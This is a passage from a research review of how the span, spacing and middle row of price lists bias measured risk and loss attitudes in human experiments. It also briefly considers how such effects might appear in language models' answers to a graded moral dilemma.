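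Their model also accounts for an old puzzle about two gambles, a 19% chance of $23.50 and a 94% chance of $4.75. Both have an average payoff of about $4.47. Most people choose the safer gamble when they must pick one, yet put a higher price on the riskier one. In Shubatt and Yang's simulation, the price list for each gamble runs from zero to that gamble's prize, so the centre is $11.75 for the risky gamble and about $2.38 for the safe one. The pull toward the centre raises the risky gamble's price and, if anything, lowers the safe one's. The pull is also stronger for the risky gamble because it is harder to compare with money.

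### The list as evidence about what is normal

A respondent who is unsure what a confidence is worth might assume that the researcher had good reason for choosing the stakes. A list that stops at $900 suggests that most people would have switched by then, while one that continues to $1,700 suggests that some people would not have. The respondent can then use the amounts on the list as evidence, along with their own first guess.

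Suppose a respondent's first guess is $650 and it gives equal weight to that guess and the list's average stake. On lists A and B the average equals the middle row's stake, so this respondent switches at $600 and $900, the same points as one who aims halfway between the first guess and the middle row. On list C the average is about $381, which gives a threshold of about $516 and a switch at $520. That average lies between the middle row's stake and the midpoint of the range, so this respondent's threshold would fall less than that of one drawn to the middle row.

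Inferring what is normal from the list can be reasonable rather than a mistake. The inference should also depend on information about the source of the list. If the researcher says that a computer drew the stakes at random, the list is no longer evidence of what is normal, so the effect should weaken, whereas a preference for the middle row itself should not change.

People may learn from a set of amounts without thinking about the researcher's intentions. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) models a person who perceives a percentage imprecisely and corrects the impression using expectations about which percentages are common. The analysis distinguishes two effects on judgements, a push away from the ends of the scale and a pull towards common values. In one experiment, people estimated proportions of dots. The proportions clustered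 around two values, and the expectations the researchers inferred from the answers followed this new distribution. If stakes work like percentages, the low, crowded part of list C would attract judgements, while on the evenly spaced list A only the ends would matter. But the participants learned by seeing many displays, and a respondent usually sees a price list once.

A respondent could also draw inferences from the stakes when each is presented separately. If a prompt mentions only a $900 loss, the respondent might infer that $900 is a plausible price for a confidence. It would then set a higher price at higher stakes, which would flatten the choice curve.

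### Weights that depend on the range

In the accounts so far, a wider list with a higher middle tends to raise the switch point. Two economic theories about attention predict opposite effects of a wider range. In relative thinking, a theory by Benjamin Bushong, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein, a given difference in an attribute seems smaller when the attribute's range is wide, just as $10 off seems minor on a page of expensive products. In focusing, a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl, a wide range draws attention to the attribute and gives it more weight.

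Somerville (2022), in *Supplement to "Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice"*, expresses both with one parameter. The weight on an attribute with range Δ can take the form Δ^γ. A positive γ gives focusing, a negative γ gives relative thinking, and zero gives ordinary preferences. To apply this to the dilemma, suppose the respondent treats all the rows as one set of options. The range of money then runs from zero, the loss averted by keeping the confidence, to the highest stake *M*. The range of loyalty is the confidence's worth of $650. The respondent breaks the confidence when *M*^γ · *X* exceeds 650^γ · 650, so the threshold is

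*X* = 650 · (650/*M*)^γ.

With γ = −0.5 (relative thinking), the threshold is about $765 on list A and $1,051 on list B. With γ = 0.5 (focusing), it is about $552 on list A and $402 on list B. So doubling the span raises the switch point under relative thinking and lowers it under focusing. Spacing doesn't affect the threshold in either theory, because lists A and C have the same highest stake.

Somerville also proves that neither theory changes a choice when the respondent sees only two options. The range of money is then *X*, and the range of loyalty is 650. A larger range can raise or lower the weight of each unit, but both theories assume that the larger difference still counts for more in total. The respondent therefore breaks the confidence exactly when *X* exceeds $650. Both theories thus predict that presenting each choice separately removes the effect of the span completely, and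 few of the other accounts make such a clear prediction.

### Which mechanisms could operate in a language model

All these theories are about people, so we can only infer that they apply to a model trained on text. Learning from the list is perhaps the easiest to imagine in a model, because it requires neither a poor memory nor a noisy sense of value. When people write down a series of prices or options, the reasonable answer is usually inside the series, and a model could learn that pattern from its training text. It might also recognise an economist's price list and reproduce the answers people typically give.

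Range and rank could matter in joint presentation, where every stake is in the prompt. The money ratings that Marks and Vollberg collected fit this idea, since they became nearly proportional to the amounts when all the sums appeared together. Brown and Matthews's explanation, which relies on forgetting, is less convincing for a model because the crowded rows stay in the prompt. Still, a model may weight some rows more than others, which could produce the same result.

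In their work on decision by sampling, Stewart and colleagues could not inspect people's memories, so they estimated the contents from written language. They counted search-engine results for different delays, and looked up 71 phrases for probability, such as "highly unlikely", in a collection of about 100 million words of English. The ranks of those phrases gave a probability-weighting curve close to the curves that other researchers had fitted to choices between gambles. A language model learns from this kind of text directly, so its judgements could reflect how often different amounts occur even if it doesn't draw a sample and count ranks. This influence from training would be the same for every list, and would make the model's switch point more stable.

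Simonson's account could apply if training has taught a model to give answers that people find balanced and easy to defend. If so, asking the model to explain its choice should strengthen the pull toward the middle. Shubatt and Yang's mathematics assumes that the respondent combines noisy signals correctly, which a model may not do. A looser version is plausible, in which a model relies on the list when it has no clear answer. In that case, models whose choice curves are flat when the stakes are presented separately would shift the most when they are presented together.

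### Predictions for the three lists

The table gives the first stake at which the respondent breaks the confidence, using the values worked out for each theory. For compromise choice and hard comparisons, it assumes the effect is at full strength. A weaker effect would put the switch between the stake shown and the one for a stable preference. Small differences between lists A and C can be due to rounding up to the next listed stake. For example, a respondent who uses only the range has a threshold of $580 on both lists, but the next stake up is $600 on one and $684 on the other.

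A higher switch point on list B than on list A would be evidence against focusing and a stable preference, but it would be consistent with all the other theories. Comparing lists A and C separates those remaining theories better. Theories based on rank or row position predict that the switch point will fall clearly from A to C, while those based on range position or relative thinking predict no change beyond rounding.

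| Account | List A | List B | List C | Separate presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference of $650 | $700 | $700 | $684 | Same switches |
| Range position only (*w* = 1) | $600 | $1,100 | $684 | No prediction without remembered amounts |
| Range and rank equally (*w* = 0.5) | $600 | $1,100 | $520 | No prediction without remembered amounts |
| Rank only (*w* = 0) | $600 | $1,100 | $395 | No prediction without remembered amounts |
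| Decision by sampling, with eight remembered losses | $600 | $900 | $520 | One threshold for all lists, just above $450 |
| Compromise choice of the middle row | $500 | $900 | $300 | No pull |
| Hard comparisons | About $500 | About $900 | About $300 | Noisy answers, but no pull |
| Inference from the average stake | $600 | $900 | $520 | No list effect unless the prompt hints at the range |
| Relative thinking (γ = −0.5) | $800 | $1,100 | $900 | One threshold for all lists, $650 |
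| Focusing (γ = 0.5) | $600 | $500 | $684 | One threshold for all lists, $650 |

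## Human experiments that move or cut the list

Economists and psychologists have tested whether people's choices depend on the other rows of a list. Some moved the middle rows and left the ends alone, others removed rows from one end, and others offered only low or only high answers. Participants chose between gambles, or between gambles and money, and none faced a moral dilemma like the one about the confidence. The results therefore show that changing a list can change people's answers about risk, but they don't show how much it would change other kinds of choice.

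### Moving the middle rows

In 2010, Beauchamp and colleagues recruited 550 people online and gave each of them 64 price lists with seven rows. On most lists the fixed option was a gamble and the rows offered sure amounts. For 28 lists of gains, each participant had a one-in-six chance of being paid according to one of their choices. The remaining lists, most of which involved losses, used hypothetical money.

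The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the lists. All five had the same gambles and the same highest and lowest amounts, and differed only in the five rows in between. They called the versions "Pulls", because the positive ones pull the amounts in these rows towards zero and the negative ones pull them away. The table shows the five lists for a 50% chance of $100, which participants saw with the highest amount first.

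| Version | Sure amounts in dollars | Middle row | γ if indifferent at the middle row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull 2 | 0, 2.30, 6.20, 12.70, 23.40, 41.20, 70.70 | $12.70 | 0.66 |
| Pull 1 | 0, 5.90, 13.40, 22.90, 35.20, 50.80, 70.70 | $22.90 | 0.53 |
| Pull 0 | 0, 11.80, 23.60, 35.40, 47.10, 58.90, 70.70 | $35.40 | 0.33 |
| Pull −1 | 0, 19.90, 35.50, 47.80, 57.30, 64.80, 70.70 | $47.80 | 0.06 |
| Pull −2 | 0, 29.50, 47.30, 58.00, 64.50, 68.40, 70.70 | $58.00 | −0.27 |

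In the last column, γ measures risk aversion and equals one minus the exponent σ in Bob's utility function from the first section. Someone with γ = 0 cares only about the average payoff, and someone with a positive γ is cautious. A person who always switched at the middle row, whatever it offered, would look very cautious in Pull 2 and risk-seeking in Pull −2. The range midpoint is about $35 in every version, so a person who judged amounts only by their position in the range would give the same answer each time, apart from rounding.

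Four of the lists measured loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. On one, participants could accept or refuse a coin flip that would lose them $25 or win them an amount that rose from $0 to $75. The middle row offered a win of $13 in Pull 2 and $62 in Pull −2. Someone who first accepted at $62 would seem to weigh losses about two and a half times as heavily as gains, and someone who first accepted at $13 about half as heavily.

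The researchers first fitted a standard model that ignored row position, and its estimates shifted with the middle row. The loss-aversion parameter λ, which is 1 when losses and gains count equally, was 1.75 in Pull −2 and 1.06 in Pull 2. The Pull 2 estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 1, so an economist who had used only that version could have concluded that the participants were not loss averse. For gambles over losses, the curvature of the utility function changed sign between these two extreme versions. The sign was consistent with prospect theory, the leading psychological theory of risky choice, only in Pull 2.

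The list had less influence on choices about gains. The fitted trend for γ rises from 0.27 in Pull −2 to 0.44 in Pull 2, so participants looked cautious throughout. That change is less than a fifth of the gap between the extreme versions in the table, although γ alone understates the shift because the estimates of probability weighting also moved towards more caution. The list seems to have moved people part of the way to the middle row. A simple count of choices would have given the opposite impression because, as Beauchamp and colleagues point out, participants took the sure gain less often in Pull 2 than in Pull −2. They did so because many of the sums offered in Pull 2 were small.

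### A penalty for distance from the middle

To separate preferences from the pull of the list, Beauchamp and colleagues added a term for each row's position. In their model, a participant takes the alternative in row *i* instead of the fixed option when

*ε* < (*U*ᵢ − *U*_f)/*s* + *c*ᵢ.

*U*ᵢ is the value of the alternative in row *i*, and *U*_f that of the fixed option. The scale *s* sets how much a difference in value matters compared with noise and row position, and the researchers estimated it separately for gambles of different sizes. The model draws the noise *ε* once per list from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. That draw makes a person more or less cautious on all seven rows at once, so the model never produces two switches on one list.

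The row term *c*ᵢ does the new work. A positive value makes the participant more likely to take the alternative than their preference warrants, and a negative value makes them less likely to. The researchers assumed that it follows a smooth curve and adds up to zero over the seven rows, which gives

*c*ᵢ = π₁(*i* − 4) + π₂(*i*² − 20).

Row 4 is the middle of the list, π₁ sets how steeply the term falls from top to bottom, and π₂ allows the fall to be uneven. The best sums come first, so if people are drawn to switch near the middle, the term is positive at the top and negative at the bottom. The positive values make people less likely to refuse the sure sum too early, and the negative values make them less likely to accept it for too long, so the term acts as a penalty on switching far from row 4.

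The value of a gamble comes from prospect theory. For a gamble that pays *x*_H with probability *p* and a smaller gain *x*_L otherwise,

*U* = *w*(*p*) · *u*(*x*_H) + (1 − *w*(*p*)) · *u*(*x*_L),

with *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) and *w*(*p*) = exp(−β(−ln *p*)^α).

The parameter γ again measures the curvature of utility. The function *w* turns a stated probability into the weight a person gives it, and α and β set its shape and height. For losses, the model applies *u* to the size of the loss and multiplies the result by −λ.

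#### The size of the pull

The researchers estimated π₁ at −0.134 and π₂ at 0.002 on the lists of gains. The row term therefore falls from about 0.36 in row 1 to almost zero in row 4 and −0.34 in row 7. At either end of the list, a row's position had about the same effect as a third of a standard deviation of noise.

They also converted the row terms into money, using the approximation that *s* grows in proportion to the value of the gamble. In a list of gains, people chose in the top row as though the gamble's payoffs were 20% smaller than they were, and in the bottom row as though they were 22% larger. Across the sets of lists, the effect in the top and bottom rows was between 17% and 23% of the fixed option's monetary value.

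A pull of the same strength can move the switch point a lot on one list and not at all on another, depending on the amounts the rows offer. By the gains estimates, a typical participant values a 50% chance of $100 at about $28. In Pull −2, the sixth row from the top offers $29.50, which this person ought to accept. But the row's position makes the gamble seem 14% better, or worth about $32, so the person refuses. A researcher who ignored row position would place the certainty equivalent between $29.50 and $47.30, when it is below $29.50. In Pull 2, the nearest rows offer $41.20 and $23.40, and the same person accepts the first and refuses the second with or without the effect of row position.

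#### Agreement between the corrected estimates

If the row term accounts for the list's influence, the corrected estimates of γ and λ should no longer depend on the version. The researchers tested this by letting each parameter change linearly across the five versions. The table gives the total change from Pull −2 to Pull 2, with standard errors in brackets.

| Parameter | Row position ignored | Row position included |
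|---|---|---|
| γ, all lists | +0.17 (0.04) | +0.03 (0.07) |
| γ, gains | +0.16 (0.05) | +0.04 (0.07) |
| γ, losses | +0.25 (0.05) | −0.13 (0.10) |
| λ | −0.59 (0.09) | −0.21 (0.12) |

None of the three corrected changes in γ is distinguishable from zero. About a third of the shift in λ remains, and it is borderline significant. The correction clearly removes most of the dependence on the list, but the versions may agree less closely than these results suggest, because the standard errors grew, with increases ranging from a third to slightly more than a doubling. For losses, the corrected γ could still differ noticeably between versions, in the direction opposite to the original shift.

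Agreement between versions also can't show that the corrected preference is the true one. The researchers made the row terms add up to zero, which assumes that being on a list makes neither option more attractive overall. If a list made people more willing to gamble on every row, that effect would remain in γ after the correction in all five versions.

The method doesn't require five versions of each list. Switching at the middle row may imply caution in one list and boldness in another. If people keep switching near the middle of both, no single level of caution can explain their answers, and the row term in the model accounts for the pattern. This would help a researcher who already has answers to many different lists, although the estimate then relies more heavily on the assumed form of the utility function. Recording which version each person saw is not enough to correct for the pull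 toward the middle, because every version has a middle row and therefore the same kind of pull.

#### Careless answers as an alternative explanation

Participants in this experiment marked one switch point on each list and the computer filled in the other rows, so separate mistakes on different rows could not have pulled the average towards the middle. Careless clicks still could have, because someone who picks a row at random will on average pick the middle one. The model's normally distributed noise does not describe random picking well, so the row term may partly measure inattention.

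The researchers excluded 28 of the 521 people who finished because the model could not be fitted to their individual answers, which were mostly haphazard. The pull also appears in the lists of gains alone, which came first and had real money at stake. It was somewhat stronger in the hypothetical lists of losses that followed, which could reflect fatigue or a real difference between gains and losses. Participants' maths scores had almost no net relationship with the strength of the pull. This is weak evidence against carelessness as the cause, since one might expect people who find the task harder to click more randomly.

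Inattention and a preference for middle rows both make the estimates depend on the list, so researchers face the same practical problem whatever the mix of the two. The distinction still matters to anyone who wants to know whether the list changed what people thought about the gamble.

#### Earlier lists skewed towards one end

Beauchamp and colleagues followed earlier experiments that moved the middle option, including one by Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006). Skewing a list puts most of its rows near one end, so a person drawn to the middle row will switch nearer that end. Andersen and colleagues found that measured risk attitudes depended on the list's format, the procedure and the group of people tested. Their participants were still generally risk averse in every format, which fits the later finding that γ for gains changed in size but stayed positive.

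Discount rates seemed less sensitive than risk attitudes to the details of the experiment, possibly because people find delayed payments easier to compare than gambles. Results from a skewed list can't show whether this is the reason. If people sometimes chose a row at random, their switch points would also move towards the crowded end, by an amount that depended on how often they did so. The model with row terms is one way to control for the effect of a skewed list, but only under the assumptions above.

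### Removing rows from one end

Moving the middle rows changes a list's spacing but not its span. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2013), in *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, changed the span by cutting off rows. They started with the ten-row list that Holt and Laury made popular, which offers a safer and a riskier gamble in every row. The safer gamble paid €6 or €4.80, while the riskier one had a higher top prize and a lower bottom prize. The prizes stayed the same, but the chance of winning each gamble's higher prize rose with each row and reached 100% in row 10. A person who cared only about the average payoff would choose the safer gamble in the first four rows and the riskier one after that.

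The researchers gave this list and four shorter ones to 145 students in Barcelona. Each shorter list omitted three rows from the top, the bottom or both. Every student answered several lists in one session, in an order that varied between sessions. The researchers later repeated the experiment with each list upside down. Rows 6 and 7, which appear on all the lists, showed the largest differences.

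| Rows on the list | Middle | Safer choice, row 6 | Safer choice, row 7 | Row 6, list reversed | Row 7, list reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Between rows 5 and 6 | 71% | 34% | 67% | 31% |
| 4 to 10 | Row 7 | 76% | 36% | 72% | 36% |
| 3 to 9 | Row 6 | 69% | 30% | 67% | 34% |
| 2 to 8 | Row 5 | 63% | 19% | 58% | 23% |
| 1 to 7 | Row 4 | 58% | 18% | 49% | 16% |

Removing the last three rows, which have the best chances of the top prize, made students more willing to take the riskier gamble in the remaining rows. The share of safer choices fell from 71% to 58% in row 6 and from 34% to 18% in row 7. Removing the first three rows made little difference. According to the published abstract, cutting the list also changed how individuals ranked by risk aversion, so giving everyone the same short list would not reliably show who was more cautious.

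Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre argue that their students were not drawn to the middle. On the seven-row lists, the share who chose the safer gamble in the middle row ranged from 36% to 97%. If the students had simply switched there, they would have been divided more evenly. But a partial pull toward the middle is still possible. It would explain why the shares of safer choices on the four seven-row lists fall steadily as the middle moves from row 7 to row 4, for both rows and in both orders. The ten-row list fits less well, because its shares are slightly higher than the position of its middle would suggest.

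Reversing the list shows that the effect does not come from the removed rows being at the bottom of the page. It doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because a list has the same middle row in either direction. The researchers suggest that the presence of better gambles makes people more cautious, which would be consistent with some theories of risk. Starting from the list of rows 4 to 10, each step down the table replaces one of the best rows with one of the worst, so their explanation and a partial pull predict the same order.

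Random error is a less convincing explanation here. If slips are independent, removing rows can change the average switch point but not how often people choose the safer gamble in row 7. To explain a change in row 7, the rate of slips would have to differ between lists, and the shares choosing the safer gamble in rows 6 and 7 should then both move towards 50% or both move away from it. Between the full list and the list of rows 1 to 7, the share in row 6 moved towards 50% and the share in row 7 moved away, so the choices themselves appear to have shifted towards risk.

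#### A list with a fixed gamble and rising sure amounts

The second experiment by Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre is closer to a graded dilemma. The fixed option was a coin flip for €15 or €5, and the alternative was a sure amount that rose from €5 to €15 in ten nearly equal steps. The researchers cut three rows in the same four ways, tested 104 students, and found no statistically significant effect from the cuts.

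When offered a sure €8.30, 29% of students took it on the full list, 24% on the list without the lowest three rows, and 37% on the list without the highest three. At €9.45, the figures were 73%, 66% and 72%. The middle rows of the two shortened lists are €3.40 apart, at €11.70 and €8.30, but judging by the four rows the lists share, the average switch point differed by only about 25 cents. It was higher on the list with the higher middle row.

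The result suggests that the pull can be weak on a list of this kind, but each list had only about 83 answers per row, too few to show that the pull is absent. For the increase from 29% to 37% at €8.30, a rough 95% interval runs from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 22. The researchers also don't know why the two kinds of list gave such different results. Each row of the first list changes the chances in both gambles, whereas the coin flip on the second stays the same, so people may find its value easier to keep in mind.

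### Offering only low or only high answers

A stronger test moves the entire set of answers above or below what people would otherwise say. *Prospect Relativity* (Stewart, Chater and colleagues, 2003) took this idea from research on hearing. In Garner's 1954 experiment, listeners judged whether tones were more or less than half as loud as a 90-decibel reference tone. Their answers depended entirely on the range of tones they heard. Listeners placed half-loudness at about 60 decibels when the tones were between 55 and 65, at about 70 when they were between 65 and 75, and at about 80 when they were between 75 and 85.

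For money, the researchers used 20 gambles, such as a 60% chance of £400. They asked 14 students to state freely what each gamble was worth. Another 16 students chose which of four values was closest to what each gamble was worth. Half of them saw only values below the average free answer, and the rest saw only values above it. For the 60% chance of £400, the low values were £60, £80, £100 and £120. The values in each set were a sixth of a standard deviation apart, starting a sixth of a standard deviation from the average.

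The averages alone would be weak evidence, because someone who values a gamble at £150 can't choose that amount when the highest option is £120. The researchers used a test that allows for this. If people have fixed values, everyone whose value is above the average should choose the highest option in the low set, and everyone below the average should choose the lowest option in the high set. Some people close to the average would do both, so at least one of these two options must attract half or more of the choices in its set, whatever the distribution of values.

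Both shares were significantly below half. Choices were distributed similarly in the low and high sets, with the central options the most popular. The students behaved much like Garner's listeners, although there were only eight students in each group.

Participants in the first experiment might have learned over 20 questions that the available answers were always too low or always too high, and adjusted their choices. To rule this out, Stewart and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 28 people each saw ten low sets and ten high sets in a random order. The two shares were again significantly below half, but this time people more often chose options that were closer to the average free answer. Those who chose relatively high options in the low sets also tended to do so in the high sets, so differences between people persisted even though the options influenced their answers.

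Random picks could explain more of the second result than of the first. If values follow a normal distribution, about 60% of choices should go to the option nearest the average in each set. A random pick lands on that option only 25% of the time, so both shares would fall below half if more than about 28% of the picks were random. This mixture would also make options more popular the closer they are to the average, as the researchers found. It would not explain why the central options were the most popular in the first experiment.

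These experiments show what can happen when the options exclude most people's preferred answer, an extreme case for a price list. A person who dislikes every sure sum on a list can refuse them all, but these participants had to choose a value. The closest equivalent with a language model would be to ask it to pick a switch point from a menu without a "none of these" option.

### Single choices and whole lists

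Removing all the other rows leaves a single choice. Freeman and colleagues, whose experiment the first section describes, found that people gambled more often when the choice was part of a list than when it stood alone. Freeman and Guy Mayraz also address this increase in *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking* (2019).

This kind of comparison can show that the list as a whole matters, but not which feature is responsible. Adding 25 rows introduces other amounts and gives the original choice a position in the list, in addition to the payment rule and possible extra noise discussed earlier. To test the effect of the stakes, an experiment would need two lists with different amounts but the same number of rows and payment rule.

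The direction still matters for the correction by Beauchamp and colleagues, because their row terms would miss a general shift towards gambling.

### Changing the largest prize in a menu

Chen, Golman and Somerville (2024), in *Menu-dependent risk attitudes*, found no effect of a wider range of prizes on risk taking. Their preregistered experiment tested a version of focusing theory for risky choice, which predicts that people take more risk when the range is wider. They describe the null result as well powered.

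Their participants chose from menus of lotteries. In the researchers' model, a safer lottery pays a prize *z* with probability *p*, and a moderate gamble pays 2β*z* with half that probability. (This β is unrelated to the one in the weighting function.) When β = 1, the two have the same average payoff, so a cautious person needs a higher β to choose the moderate gamble. If the safer prize is $10 and someone requires a β of at least 1.2, they will take the moderate gamble only when its prize is at least $24.

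The menu also includes a third lottery, with a much larger prize but a poor average payoff. According to the theory, increasing that prize should make the moderate gamble more attractive and lower the β that people require. Chen, Golman and Somerville found that the larger prize had no effect on how often people chose the moderate gamble over the safer one.

This result is evidence against focusing in risky choice, and a purely random error rate would not have produced a difference between the menus either. But participants chose one lottery from a few shown together, rather than working through the rows of a price list, so there was no switch point that could move towards a middle row. The moderate gamble was also the intermediate option in both menus, whether the third prize was large or very large, so any preference for compromise would have cancelled out of the comparison.

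The researchers also warn that people who see a wide range first may not fully adjust when they later see a narrow one. Somerville found this carry-over in an earlier experiment on choices without risk. It could also have weakened the effects that Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre measured, because their students answered several versions of the list in a row. Beauchamp and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping each person on the same version throughout.

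## Human experiments that change the spacing of amounts

In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured certainty equivalents for a later version of prospect theory by offering seven sure amounts spaced in equal ratios, then seven more spaced in equal steps near the point where the person's answer had changed. For a gamble that pays $50 or $150, equal ratios put the middle amount at about $87, while equal steps would put it at $100. The second list reduced rounding error, but its middle was close to the first answer, so a person drawn to the middle row would tend to confirm that answer regardless of what had produced it.

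Researchers often place more amounts where they expect answers to change fastest. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, argue that this habit may help produce the pattern researchers expect. In 1999, Gonzalez and Wu used more small prizes than large ones and found that people's utility rose fastest for small prizes. In 1991, Rachlin and colleagues spaced delays in equal ratios and found that delayed money lost value fastest at first. If people judge an amount or delay by its rank among the others they see, as decision by sampling assumes, both results could come partly from the spacing.

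### Crowding the amounts at one end

In their first experiment, Stewart and colleagues asked students to choose between pairs of gambles, such as a 60% chance of £200 and a certain £10. Prizes ranged from £10 to £500 for everyone, but the four prizes in between were £200 or less for half the students and £310 or more for the other half. Combining the six prizes with five probabilities gave 150 pairs in which one gamble had the larger prize and the other had the higher chance of winning.

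The researchers didn't assume a particular shape for the utility curve. They gave each prize its own utility *u*, set the utility of £500 at 1, and looked for the values that best explained the choices. If the safer gamble pays *y* with probability *q* and the riskier one pays *x* with probability *p*, their model is

Pr(safer) = *b*[*q* · *u*(*y*)]^θ / (*b*[*q* · *u*(*y*)]^θ + [*p* · *u*(*x*)]^θ),

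where *b* allows for a general leaning towards safe or risky options and θ sets how reliably people choose the better one. They used similar models for probabilities and delays.

| What varied | Set crowded at the low end | Comparison set | Difference between the fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes | £10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 | £10, 310, 410, 460, 490, 500 | Extra pounds add less and less utility with the first set, more and more with the second |
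| Prizes | £10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 | £100, 200, 300, 400, 500 | Same curve with the first set, nearly a straight line with the second |
| Probabilities | 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 99% | 1, 50, 90, 95, 98, 99% | A 50% chance has more weight with the first set |
| Delays | 1 day, 2 days, 1 week, 2 weeks, 1 month, 2 months, 6 months, 1 year | 1 day, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months, 1 year | Money loses value faster at first with the first set |

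In the experiment in the table's first row, students who saw mostly small prizes seemed to value £200 more highly than the other students valued £310. Rank explains this easily, because £200 is larger than four of the other five prizes in its set, while £310 is larger than only one. The effect was about as large as the differences between individuals. It was equally strong in both halves of the choices, and it also appeared in a version that never showed students a list of the available prizes.

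The researchers assigned students to the two groups at random, yet an economist reading these curves would conclude that one group was cautious and the other liked risk. The groups answered mostly different questions, so the curves could differ because spacing changed what people chose, or because the same preferences produce different curves when the model used to estimate them is slightly wrong.

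### Fourteen new experiments

Alempaki, Canic and colleagues (2019) set out to separate these explanations in *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes*. The seven researchers came from psychology and economics and included Stewart himself. They called the project a "quasi-adversarial collaboration" because they had different interests in the result. They ran 14 new experiments and reanalysed five of the original ones, covering 1,880 people in total.

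The fitted curves again depended on spacing. Seven of the eight new experiments that stayed close to the original design reproduced the effect. Across all 19 experiments, the crowded-low set raised the fitted value of a matched prize or probability by 0.17 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.22) on a scale where the largest prize or probability counts as 1.

Four of the new experiments then removed the supposed cause by giving each participant questions from both sets in one random sequence, with nothing to show which set a question came from. Everyone saw the same mixture of amounts, so decision by sampling predicts a single curve. When the researchers separated the answers by set, they still found two curves, with a gap of 0.13, compared with 0.19 when different people saw different sets. The interval for the smaller figure, from 0.03 to 0.24, includes the larger one. Spacing may still have changed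 some choices, but most of the gap probably has another source.

#### Identical choices in both sets

A more direct test, which needs no utility curve, compares choices between the same gambles in different sets. Both sets in the table's second row contain £100, £200 and £500, so some pairs of gambles appeared in both. One pair offered an 80% chance of £100 or a 20% chance of £500. In the crowded set, £100 is higher than three of the other five prizes, while in the evenly spaced set it is the lowest prize. If a prize's value were simply its rank, the safer gamble would score 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in the crowded set and zero in the evenly spaced one, while the riskier gamble would score 0.2 in both. People would therefore switch from the safer gamble in the crowded set to the riskier one in the evenly spaced set.

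Alempaki and colleagues found 20 such pairs, each answered by at least 300 people per condition. People chose the safer gamble slightly less often in the crowded set, the opposite of the prediction (odds ratio 0.90, 95% interval 0.83 to 0.97). If half the people chose the safer gamble in the even set, about 47% would have done so in the crowded one.

#### How a wrong model bends the curve

To find out where the two curves came from, the researchers simulated 200 people who all had the same utility curve, *x*^0.9, and sometimes made mistakes. When the typical size of the mistakes was the same for every choice, the fitting procedure recovered roughly the right curve from both sets. But when mistakes grew with the gap between the best and worst payoffs in a choice, the procedure produced two different curves, much like those from the real participants. The formula has no term for mistakes that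 grow this way, so the fitting procedure adjusts the utilities to compensate, and the adjustment depends on which prizes are in the set.

A little extra caution had a similar effect in another simulation. The researchers made the safer gamble more attractive only when the two prizes were £200 and £300, £300 and £400, or £400 and £500. These pairs exist only in the evenly spaced set. The curve from that set became almost straight, while the curve from the crowded set stayed curved.

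The simulations show that a difference between fitted curves is weak evidence of a change in preference, though Alempaki and colleagues don't claim that either simulation describes how people choose. Researchers rarely know the right model, so an estimate can depend on the amounts they use even when people's choices don't. The logistic curves that researchers fit to a language model's answers carry the same risk. If a model's errors are larger at some stakes than at others, two lists with different spacing could yield different fitted switch points from the same behaviour.

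### Changing the ranges of gains and losses

Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, tested whether loss aversion depends on the range of amounts people see. They asked people to accept or reject coin flips that would win them one amount or lose them another. In an earlier study of this kind, with gains up to $40 and losses up to $20, people had weighed losses about twice as heavily as gains. Decision by sampling predicts this ratio because, in those ranges, a $10 loss is halfway up the losses and a $20 gain is halfway up the gains. If this explanation is right, changing the ranges should change the ratio.

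Walasek and Stewart tested this in four experiments, the last in a laboratory with real money. In the first two, each range had eight evenly spaced amounts, from $6 to $20 or from $12 to $40, which gave 64 coin flips. They estimated loss aversion, λ, by fitting

log odds of accepting = β₀ + β₁ · gain − β₂ · loss

to each person's answers and dividing β₂ by β₁. The table gives the median λ in each condition.

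| Experiment | Both up to $20 | Larger gains than losses | Larger losses than gains | Both up to $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, $20 and $40 | 1.00 | 1.79 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Second, $20 and $40 | 1.01 | 1.59 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Third, $20 and $60 | Not tested | 2.28 | 1.01 | Not tested |
| Fourth, $20 and $40 | Not tested | 1.81 | 0.93 | 1.23 |

Loss aversion seemed to vanish when gains and losses covered the same range, and sometimes to reverse when losses covered the wider range. The third experiment fits the theory less well. With losses up to $60 and gains up to $20, the loss-aversion coefficient λ should have fallen well below 1, but it stayed near 1.

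#### The objection and the reply

In *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, André and de Langhe objected that the conditions contained different gambles, so the estimates of λ did not measure the same thing. In the first two experiments, only $12, $16 and $20 appear in both ranges, which leaves nine coin flips that everyone faced. When they estimated λ from the shared gambles alone, the differences between conditions disappeared.

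Walasek and colleagues conceded the point about λ in their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* (2021). But they also counted how often people accepted the gambles shared across conditions, and found very large differences in the direction their theory predicted. People accepted the same coin flip less often when the other gambles had larger gains, and more often when the other gambles had larger losses.

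These findings are compatible, because a person can become more or less willing to gamble without changing how they weigh losses against gains. Suppose someone ranks the 64 coin flips by average payoff and accepts the better half. When gains run up to $40 and losses up to $20, the gain exceeds the loss in 55 of the 64, so this person can be selective and rejects all nine shared gambles. When the ranges are swapped, the gain exceeds the loss in only six, and the same person accepts all nine. This person weighs gains and losses equally in both cases, so λ stays at 1.

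This rule is close to switching at the middle row of a price list. Walasek and Stewart argued against it in their original paper because it would produce differences in β₀ between conditions, and they found none. The reply weakens that argument by reporting that this kind of task can't reliably separate a general reluctance to gamble from loss aversion. It also randomly splits a large set of choices from another experiment and estimates each person's λ from each half. People who ranked in the middle on one half could rank among the most or the least loss averse on the other.

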